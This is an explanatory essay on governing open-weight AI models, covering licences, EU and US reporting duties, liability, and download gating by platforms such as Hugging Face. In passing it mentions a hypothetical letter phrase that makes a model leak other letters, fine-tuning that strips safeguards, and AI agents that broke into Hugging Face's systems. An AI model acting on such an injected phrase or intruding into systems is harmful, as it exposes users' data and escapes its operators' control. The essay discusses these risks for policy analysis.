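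Public notice is riskier when an attacker could exploit the flaw. Suppose a certain phrase in an incoming letter made Heron reveal the contents of other letters. An advisory that named the phrase would reach attackers at the same time as hospitals, and many hospitals would take weeks to update. Software maintainers with the same problem sometimes warn a few large users privately first. Larch could do this with the inference providers that offer Heron, which it can find without download records because they advertise the models they run. One provider may serve more people than all 2,900 sources in Hugging Face's records, so a few private messages could protect a large share of Heron's users before the flaw became public. Hospitals running their own copies would have to wait for the advisory.

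## Who is accountable for use that the developer cannot observe?

A developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, but it can forbid some uses in the licence. If someone breaks the licence on a private computer, the developer can't act until it finds out. Laws in the EU and some US states add duties that don't depend on the licence, but a developer can report an incident only once it knows about it.

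### Use restrictions in licences

BigCode released StarCoder under an OpenRAIL licence (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). Like an ordinary open-source licence, it lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. It also lists forbidden uses, such as generating malware, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence without such a list, and published its usage policy separately.

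Someone who breaks an OpenRAIL licence may lose the permission it gave, so BigCode could try to sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. The copyright claim is uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process sets their values. The contract claim works only against people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the files on a memory stick may never have seen the terms.

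BigCode would also have to learn of the breach. If somebody uses StarCoder to write ransomware on a private server, BigCode will probably hear about it only if a colleague, a victim or a security researcher reports it. It would then need evidence that the code came from StarCoder rather than another model. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documentation, use policies and licences, but concedes that these also need technical means of detecting misuse, strong enforcement and suitable laws.

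The restrictions probably have most effect on organisations that want to obey them. A hospital's lawyers may read the licence and stop a project before it starts, without BigCode hearing of it. A licence is unlikely to deter someone willing to extort money with ransomware.

### How far restrictions travel

A derivative inherits its parent's weights, but it shows the parent's use restrictions only if the uploader repeats them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often uploaders do this. They collected data on 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025, identified 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives, and used a program to search the licences for restrictions on harmful uses. When tested on 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled, the program found 91% of the licences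 with such restrictions, and 96% of those it flagged did contain them.

Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants over as many as ten generations. The share that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, the share after h generations is

2^(−h/1.31),

which gives 59% of the children, 35% of the grandchildren and 20% of the great-grandchildren.

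Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions apply to a model. An outsider can't do this if the model or any of its ancestors lacks a recognisable licence, or, for some merged models, because the parents' terms conflict. The restrictions could be worked out for only 38% of the original models' direct children. The share was above half in some of the next three generations, but fell to 26% in the sixth and 9% in the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there.

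The problem starts closer to the original model than the term suggests. An investigator who picks a model derived directly from a restricted one has a 62% chance of being unable to tell which terms apply, and the first few generations contain the most models.

The study measures what the public can see, which isn't the same as what the law requires. BigCode's ban on malware may still bind someone who uses a third-generation derivative of StarCoder, even if the two uploaders in between left the ban out. That person might break the terms without knowing they exist, and BigCode would have trouble showing that the person should have known about them.

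Merging models adds a smaller problem, because the merged model can lose its parents' use restrictions. Merged models carried a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when only some of their parents had use restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with a known licence had them. Xu and colleagues caution that differences in the models' ages may explain part of the gap.

Licence terms seem to persist better in ordinary software than in fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on one with a GPL licence, which requires derivatives to keep the same terms. They scored each licence from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the GPL. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ. A plausible reason for the contrast is that a Python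 package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model can contain its parent's weights without naming the parent.

Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that a platform could adopt for models without a licence. Copying restrictions down from an ancestor didn't move the horizon when the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of these models, partly because many had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. It moved the horizon from 7 generations to 8.5 on average at 50% enforcement, and to 19.8 at 75%. But the simulation treats a model as restricted if nobody upstream had declared anything, so some of this gain comes from that assumption rather than from better information about what the original developers wanted.

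In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that many uploaders neglect even the simplest licence duties. They studied permissive licences like MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and the copyright notice. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, model and application were all labelled as permissively licensed.

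Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. When a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. Jewitt and colleagues left out applications that no GitHub user had starred and most models without a "like" on Hugging Face, so abandoned projects don't explain the result.

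This audit didn't cover use restrictions, and a missing licence file does no direct harm. But people who leave out a file that takes a minute to add are unlikely to be more careful with a long list of forbidden uses. A developer whose own page lacks the licence text will also find it harder to show which terms a user accepted.

### EU duties and the exemption for open models

The EU AI Act applies regardless of the licence terms. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. The Act calls these developers "providers", which is a separate term from "inference providers".

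*Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that developers of free and open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still have copyright duties. For example, those who follow the EU's Code of Practice must warn users in the model's documentation against infringing uses, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use the model freely, so it is less clear that a model under an OpenRAIL licence, which restricts some uses, would qualify.

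The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

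6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

nearly four times the threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about a fifth of the threshold. The models that a clinic can most easily run in private are therefore the least likely to come under the stricter rules.

The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

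### Monitoring that preserves privacy

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to keep monitoring a model after release, to check that its risks are still acceptable. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which developers must take into account but don't have to adopt individually. The ninth is "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of the model's inputs and outputs, with tools such as watermarks. The clause isn't specific to open models, and it doesn't define "privacy-preserving".

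A developer could comply fairly easily on a service it hosts. The developer could use a program to count conversations by topic, then delete the text and keep only the totals.

To monitor use on the clinic's computer, the developer would need reporting code in a program that it usually doesn't make and that the user can often alter. Watermarks can't replace this code, because they don't record prompts. If the clause required logs from every downloaded copy, a developer could comply only by not publishing the weights.

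If the clause is read as one example among eleven, the developer has much less to do. It could collect feedback, offer forms for reporting incidents and pay people who find flaws. It could also watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model, and gather reports of licence breaches. All of these methods are on the Code's list, and none requires access to anyone's prompts. The developer could also ask inference providers for totals by topic, though it would have to consider whether small totals could identify a customer. The Code specifically requires monitoring inside a product only if the developer itself provides or deploys that product.

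The Code's ten commitments don't exempt open-weight models from monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for these models, claims that because monitoring them is difficult, the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users. A sensible developer would emphasise those measures, but the commitments on monitoring would still apply.

Safeguards before release matter more for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If a model's risks become unacceptable, a developer that has signed the Code must act, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code's examples of safety measures include opening access gradually and not publishing the weights at first.

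### Reporting serious incidents

A developer that has signed the Code must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Once it learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

Suppose Heron 2, the invented model that misreads decimal commas, had systemic risk, and a pharmacist told Larch on 1 March that a patient had died after a misread dose. Larch would have to send a first report by 11 March, even if the patient had died in December. It would also have to analyse the cause, including the prompts that led to the error. Only the hospital has those prompts, so Larch would have to ask for them or record in its report that it doesn't have them.

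If the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when a developer learns of it, the developer could benefit from not looking. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring developers to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Developers must also tell users and the makers of derivative models how to report an incident. Researchers linked to China's military built a chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, which came to light through a research paper. A developer with these duties would have had a reason to search for such papers.

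California has its own reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York will soon have one, the RAISE Act. California's law has no exemption for open-weight models, and members of the public can also report incidents to the state. But it covers only very large models and extreme events, such as a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not normally cover Heron's wrong doses.

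| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Models covered | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied in the Code | Act in force; Code voluntary | Those with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Those that took more than 10^26 operations to train | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
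| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Very large models from large companies | 72 hours |

The US government asks less of open-weight developers. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press published an argument that the government should extend its review of AI risks to open-weight models, which the review appeared to exclude. The exclusion would apply to Meta's open models as well as the Chinese ones that many American companies use. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't create a legal duty to monitor downloaded copies. According to Reuters, the deadlines the White House announced for the accord in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls, none of which is specific to open weights.

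### When somebody else becomes responsible

A person who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20, roughly 50,000 times less. Almost nobody who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face will come near the limit, and neither would the clinic if it trained gpt-oss-20b on its own letters. The limit is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, because people can remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. Its advantage is that hobbyists don't have to produce the paperwork of a large AI company.

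For finished products, however, anyone who turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can become that system's provider under the Act, regardless of how much computing power they used. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use these systems will have to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, so the duty to keep records will fall on those who can see how the systems are used.

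The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It treats software as a product, so its maker may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. No court has yet decided whether it applies to a set of model weights on its own.

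### China's framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework notes that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit and users can't adjust them.

The framework is guidance rather than law. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. The interviewer said that version 3.0 calls for stronger security in the open-source ecosystem and sets out what people must not do when they download and use open models. This puts some of the responsibility on the people who download the models.

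The framework also calls for separate duties for model developers, service providers and users. Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### Does responsibility follow control?

One view is that whoever deploys a model should be responsible for how it is used, because they control its use. A clinic that uses gpt-oss-20b to write letters about unpaid bills chose that task, decides whether a person checks the letters and can switch the model off. OpenAI can do none of this, and making it liable for a careless letter wouldn't enable it to prevent another. Liability might instead push OpenAI to stop publishing weights or to demand reports from users' machines, which would take away the privacy that led the clinic to choose an open model.

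Supporters of this view can also cite *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that closing access to a model by itself only moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

The opposing view is that a developer chooses to give up control, so it has to answer for that choice and can't use its lack of control as an excuse. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) presents the release of gpt-oss as a deliberate choice, saying that OpenAI named the trade-off, "assessed it, and chose". Governments can now run the model on classified networks without dealing with OpenAI, which is part of the model's appeal.

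The developer is also the only party that can make every copy safer at once, by filtering the training data, testing the model and delaying release. If it bore no responsibility after publication, it would have less reason to spend money on these measures. A person can defend open release and still want developers to be held responsible for some of its consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, for example, proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should carry proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harm.

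"Foreseeable" can't mean only that some misuse was likely, because that is true of any useful general-purpose tool. American courts have a stricter test for carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose Larch could have tested Heron on European prescriptions for $5,000, and that the test would have lowered each hospital's risk of a $1 million injury by 0.1 percentage points. If one hospital uses Heron, the expected saving is 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, so Larch could reasonably skip the test. If 20 hospitals use it, the expected saving is $20,000, and skipping the test would be careless. Larch doesn't know how many hospitals use Heron, but it chose a form of release that would leave it without this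 information, so it can hardly ask a court to assume that the number is small.

### Known and unknown misuse

Meta knew by November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had modified Llama to build ChatBIT. If responsibility depends on control, the researchers and their institutes are responsible for ChatBIT, because Meta couldn't switch it off. But Meta still controlled its later releases, so even on this view it had to consider what it had learned when deciding whether and how to publish the next model.

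People who hold Meta responsible for releasing Llama's weights can cite its licence. By forbidding military use, Meta showed that it had foreseen the possibility, and it relied on a ban that it had little means of enforcing abroad. But Meta's critics also need to identify a precaution that would have worked. Requiring people to apply for access would probably not have stopped a determined applicant, so the realistic alternative was to keep the weights private. That would have been right only if Llama gave the researchers something important that they couldn't have got elsewhere, and if the harm from this outweighed the benefits of the release to everyone else. The public evidence doesn't establish either.

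Suppose the bookkeeper's colleague copies gpt-oss-20b onto a memory stick, takes it home and writes scam emails with it. OpenAI couldn't have known. If people are responsible only for what they control, the colleague alone is to blame. That seems a fair judgement of the colleague, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find out who sent the emails.

OpenAI could have known before release that some people would try to write scams with its model. If it trained the model to refuse obvious fraud and tested whether the refusals held up, it took the precautions we can fairly expect under the choice view, and it shouldn't be blamed for the colleague's emails. If it did neither, it was careless, even if it never heard of this victim. We can judge this from OpenAI's test records without seeing the colleague's prompts.

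Some people would make OpenAI pay even if it had been careful, because it is easier to find than the colleague and has more money. Companies often cover such costs by raising their prices, but OpenAI earns nothing from a copy on a memory stick. A university or small firm that publishes a model might be unable to pay. A fund that all large AI companies pay into would compensate victims without making one developer liable for a stranger's crime.

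The two views disagree most about a developer that avoids finding out. Suppose Larch closes its email address for reporting faults because it would rather not know about them. On a narrow reading of the control view, Larch is then not accountable, since it can't act on reports it never receives. But Larch controlled whether the address existed. Keeping it open and reading the reports would take some staff time but wouldn't reduce the privacy of Heron's users, who would decide what to send.

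## Should hosting platforms identify or monitor the people who download models?

After a developer uploads a model's weights, the hosting platform handles downloads from its servers. Hugging Face could ask people to identify themselves before it sends them the files, but it doesn't even require a login for most models. Some specialists in AI risk want platforms to do more checks on downloaders, at least for the most capable models.

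### Where the idea comes from

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) lists about a dozen ways to reduce these risks. One is "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking, where the law requires banks to check who their customers are. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes KYC as a way for developers to learn about their users, monitor how people use a system and grant access selectively. It also suggests releasing models in stages, and adds that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a released model that proves dangerous.

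In their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues write that once a developer no longer controls access, KYC and usage monitoring shift to "distribution platforms and downstream deployers", which they call the main remaining levers. They cite the UK institute for this, but the institute mentions distribution platforms only when discussing how to trace a model's origin. It gives KYC no special weight. The two techniques it singles out as most important are filtering the training data and auditing models with full access to them.

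A platform's "usage monitoring" covers only models that run on its own servers. If the platform checked the identity of people who download a model, it would know who has the model but not what they do with it.

### Green, yellow and red models

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk and would treat each zone differently. They count the risk from altered versions of a model as well as from the original, because other people can remove the model's safeguards.

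A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody has retrained it to cause harm. Its developer can publish the full weights with documentation and watch for problems through whatever feedback comes in. Tse and colleagues ask nothing specific of hosting platforms for these models.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take precautions. The developer might release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers, allow access only for particular purposes, or offer only an API while it decides whether to release the weights. Tse and colleagues don't specify what the platform must do, which might be anything from requiring a login to checking passports.

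The red zone is for models that exceed a limit set in advance, for example by giving too much help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends the release. If the weights are already public, a platform could at least stop further downloads.

The developer places a model in a zone by considering where people might run it, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no numerical thresholds, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. A model can also change zone. For example, one that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have fixed them.

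The framework applies only to open-weight models close to the current frontier, and Tse and colleagues say they want to avoid "imposing frictions on the broader open ecosystem". The framework therefore does not support checking the identity of everyone who uses Hugging Face, where most of the two million models are far from the frontier.

### From public counts to passports

A platform has several options short of an identity check. The table starts with the least intrusive.

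| Option | What the platform has to know about a downloader | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Public counts | Nothing beyond the request itself | A total that anyone can see |
| Aggregate reports | Nothing beyond the request itself, unless it removes repeat downloads | Totals by country, week or version |
| Login | An account and an email address | Nothing, unless the platform passes details on |
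| Approval of named users | A name, contact details and often a stated purpose | The same details, and the power to refuse |
| Identity check | Proof of the person's legal name | A verified name, or only confirmation that the check succeeded |
| Staged release | Nothing until the weights are public | The prompts and accounts of people who use the hosted version |

A login shows only that someone controls an email address, and anyone can create a new one in a minute. An identity check is much harder to fake because it relies on a document such as a passport. An outside company could examine the passport and tell Hugging Face that account 5312 had passed, without giving Hugging Face the user's name unless a court ordered it to. The outside company would still have a list of names, but a thief would have to break into both companies to learn who had downloaded what.

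Staged release intrudes on fewer people but reveals more about each of them, because they have to use the model on the developer's servers.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher told eWeek that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026).

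Paying subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model on the day it was announced, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Tse and colleagues' account, in which selected security partners got access first and others followed, is therefore too simple, but eWeek reported that Z.AI limited the more sensitive features for exploiting flaws to vetted partners. As the host, Z.AI could log the subscribers' prompts, link them to accounts and cut off anyone who seemed to be planning an attack.

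Z.AI lost that ability on 28 August, when the weights appeared on Hugging Face (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). After that, it could see little more about the downloaded copies than any visitor to the model's page, unless it bought Hugging Face's more detailed records. In early September that page, also titled *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Even the smallest compressed version that Cornelißen lists takes up 217 gigabytes, so very few of those downloads can be from people running the model on an ordinary computer.

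The licence also requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, counting affiliates, to pass Z.AI's security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. This rule covers a handful of cloud companies that might serve the model to millions of people, and it needs no information about individual downloaders. It doesn't cover smaller inference providers, and an attacker with a private copy would ignore it.

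Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. The delay was short compared with the head start that defenders already had from closed models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK institute found in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. But partners who tested GLM-5.3 itself could learn which flaws it was likely to find, and fix some of them first.

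### Thinking Machines' plan

Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, described a longer series of stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). A developer might first offer a model to a small group through an API, then to the public with monitoring, and only later publish the weights. In the first two stages, the developer hosts the model, so it can read prompts and answers and close accounts.

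Hosted fine-tuning can be a middle option. Customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, as they do on Tinker, the company's own service. The developer can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw access. It could also check the training data for signs that a customer was trying to remove the safeguards. Vetted safety researchers could study the model's internal workings under controlled conditions.

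Thinking Machines stresses that a model doesn't have to progress to open weights, and it hasn't yet settled what evidence would justify each step. It didn't take its own Inkling model through these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company published Inkling's full weights at launch but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The company had run its own tests, hired four outside organisations to look for dangers, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available, so the company saw little reason to wait.

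Both cases suggest that staged release lets a developer learn how a model is used, but only from people willing to be observed. A clinic that wants an open-weight model so that patients' letters stay on its own computer would have to skip the hosted stages or use the model only for non-confidential work during them.

### What a platform could gain by checking

Checking downloaders at the platform is practical because so many people download from the same place. *Economies of Open Intelligence* calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, though it gives no market share. If Hugging Face and ModelScope both adopted a rule, it would probably cover most ordinary downloads, whereas a rule for developers would need thousands of them to agree.

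The platform could also warn people about flaws. In the invented case of Heron 2, the model that misreads decimal commas, Hugging Face could email only 900 of 2,900 sources because the rest had downloaded it without an account. A compulsory login would have given it an email address for everyone who downloaded the model from its site. This is a good argument for logins but not for identity checks, since a hospital can receive a warning without proving its identity.

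Deterring misuse is a better argument for identity checks. Many people who would misuse a model on a whim might not do so under their own names. An experiment on Hugging Face suggests that such people are common. The watchdog AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces there without advertising them for sexual content, and 73% of the requests they received were sexual, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). More than 80% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly 7% involved a minor.

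But these people used a tool in a web browser without downloading anything, so the experiment is stronger evidence for monitoring hosted tools, where somebody can block a prompt before it does harm, than for monitoring downloads. AI Forensics found signs of output moderation in only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces. Hugging Face has reportedly said that it isn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and Hassan asked the company to explain why.

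The benefit of an identity check on downloads depends on how many people it would deter and what they would have done with the model. Suppose 100,000 people want a model, 100 of them intend to misuse it, and a passport check deters half of those 100 and 5% of everyone else. The check stops 50 people who would have misused the model and 4,995 who would not, or about 100 legitimate users for each misuser. The platform also collects identity records on the other 94,955 people, 50 of whom still plan to misuse the model. The check would not be worthwhile if the 50 misusers it stopped would have written spam, but it might be if several would have attacked hospitals.

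How close current models come to the second case is disputed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But when the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model, on 41 software-exploitation tasks in July, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. This is only partly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same set of tasks in Z.AI's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

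### Copies that escape the check

An identity check covers only people who get the model from a platform that carries it out. If each person who passes has a one in 1,000 chance of posting the files somewhere else, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999^n.

This is about 5% with 50 vetted partners and more than 99.99% with 10,000 verified downloaders. The figures are invented and assume that people act independently, but they show why vetting makes more sense for a small group before release than for many downloaders afterwards.

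GLM-5.3 had 40 derivatives listed on Hugging Face within about ten days, so a check only on Z.AI's page would have missed anyone who downloaded one of those instead. Hugging Face could extend the check to every derivative whose uploader named GLM-5.3 as the parent, but uploaders who wanted to avoid it could leave the name out.

Some of these copies are more dangerous than the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues point out that people with few skills can download these models instead of removing the safeguards themselves. A check would therefore deter few determined people, though it would inconvenience a casual user who doesn't know where else to look.

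### The cost of a list of names

A platform that checks identities holds records that hackers could steal or prosecutors could demand. US prosecutors couldn't get PyPI's own records of who had downloaded certain packages, because PyPI hadn't kept any. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. The breach would have put much more at risk if those systems had contained passport details, because users can replace a stolen access token the same day but not their names and dates of birth.

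Identification and monitoring may also deter people who have done nothing wrong. Somebody newly diagnosed with HIV may not want to show a passport before downloading a model that gives advice about it, and a dissident may fear that a government will obtain a record of the download. Safety researchers need to study models without safeguards, so their download histories can look much like those of people who want to misuse such models.

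The company that runs the checks would also gain power over who may use AI. It would have to decide whether a student without a university email address counts as a researcher, and a government that wanted to cut off users in another country would have one obvious company to pressure. The UK institute sees a less concentrated market as one of the benefits of open-weight models, and this would undermine it. An independent body could decide on applications instead. Hugging Face (2024) suggested something close to this to the US government when it described gating in which an independent organisation grants access for specific research projects.

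A US law requiring platforms to check downloaders' identities could raise constitutional questions that a platform's own policy would not, because the First Amendment restricts the government rather than private companies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should still include free-speech protections.

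### How libraries handle a similar record

Public libraries have long kept lists of who borrowed what, and librarians treat them as confidential. The American Library Association's code of ethics commits its members to keeping what people read and look up private. Nearly every US state has a law that protects library records, usually with an exception for court orders. Many libraries also delete the record linking a reader to a book once the book is returned.

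A hosting platform could copy several of these practices by keeping its list of downloaders from developers and advertisers, refusing informal police requests, and deleting entries it no longer needs. Hugging Face, by contrast, sells publishers its request-level log.

The comparison with a library fails because the two records serve different purposes. A library keeps a borrower's name to get the book back, so it no longer needs the name once the book is returned. A downloaded model is never returned, and a platform that keeps names to warn people about flaws or help investigators can always argue that it may need them later.

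A model can also do things for its user that a book can't. Someone who borrows a book on computer security still has to learn how to break into a network, while GLM-5.3 can do some of the hacking itself. This is a reason to treat a few very capable models differently, but it doesn't apply to a small model that summarises letters.

A platform could reduce the retention problem by collecting contact details only from people who want warnings. When the bookkeeper downloads a model, Hugging Face could offer to email them if anyone finds a serious flaw, and delete the address as soon as they unsubscribe. People who don't sign up would miss the warning, but the platform wouldn't have to keep a permanent list of everyone who downloads the model.

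### What platforms and advocates of open models have said

Hugging Face accepts some controls. In its 2024 comments to the US government, it argued that a well-run platform can respond more flexibly to new risks than the owner of a closed model can. The platform can post warnings, steer people to safer models, add a gate or remove a model, "drastically reducing availability". Hugging Face also acknowledged that local use is harder to monitor, and that later updates and removals don't reach files shared by torrent. It presented gating as one of several tools, to be used where it suits the model, and didn't propose checking everyone.

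Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has argued that existing cybercrime laws are probably enough to govern AI (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*). This is an argument against new legislation, so it would still allow platforms to adopt checks voluntarily.

Many AI companies signed an open letter organised by Nvidia in July 2026 against banning or limiting open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick argues that the conditions Anthropic favours would take away most of what makes open models useful. The dispute was about bans, but a strict enough identity check would raise the same objection, because people value being able to use these models without anyone's permission.

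Özcan and colleagues, who support stricter release, suggest that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, with this restriction limited to high-stakes fields. They compare the idea to restricted medical databases and concede that it would need careful new design. *Beyond the Binary* also favours a tiered approach, arguing that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

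### Does gating reduce downloads or misuse?

The argument over gating rests on little evidence. The UK institute describes its ratings of these techniques as its researchers' best guesses, and Tse and colleagues give no figures for how much a gate reduces downloads or misuse.

Hugging Face could fairly easily measure how gating affects downloads by asking willing publishers to let it gate a random half of their new models, then comparing the two groups. It would also have to count downloads of copies. If gating cut a model's downloads from 10,000 to 6,000 while an ungated copy gained 3,000, the real fall would be 10%, not 40%. Some of the fall would also come from automated tests that stopped working because they had no login.

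Measuring the effect on misuse would be much harder. Researchers would need to know how many people misused the gated and ungated models, but most of those people would have run the models on their own computers, where researchers could not observe them. Researchers could look at police cases, malware samples and victims' reports instead, but these rarely identify the model, and few would show whether the person had downloaded a gated copy.
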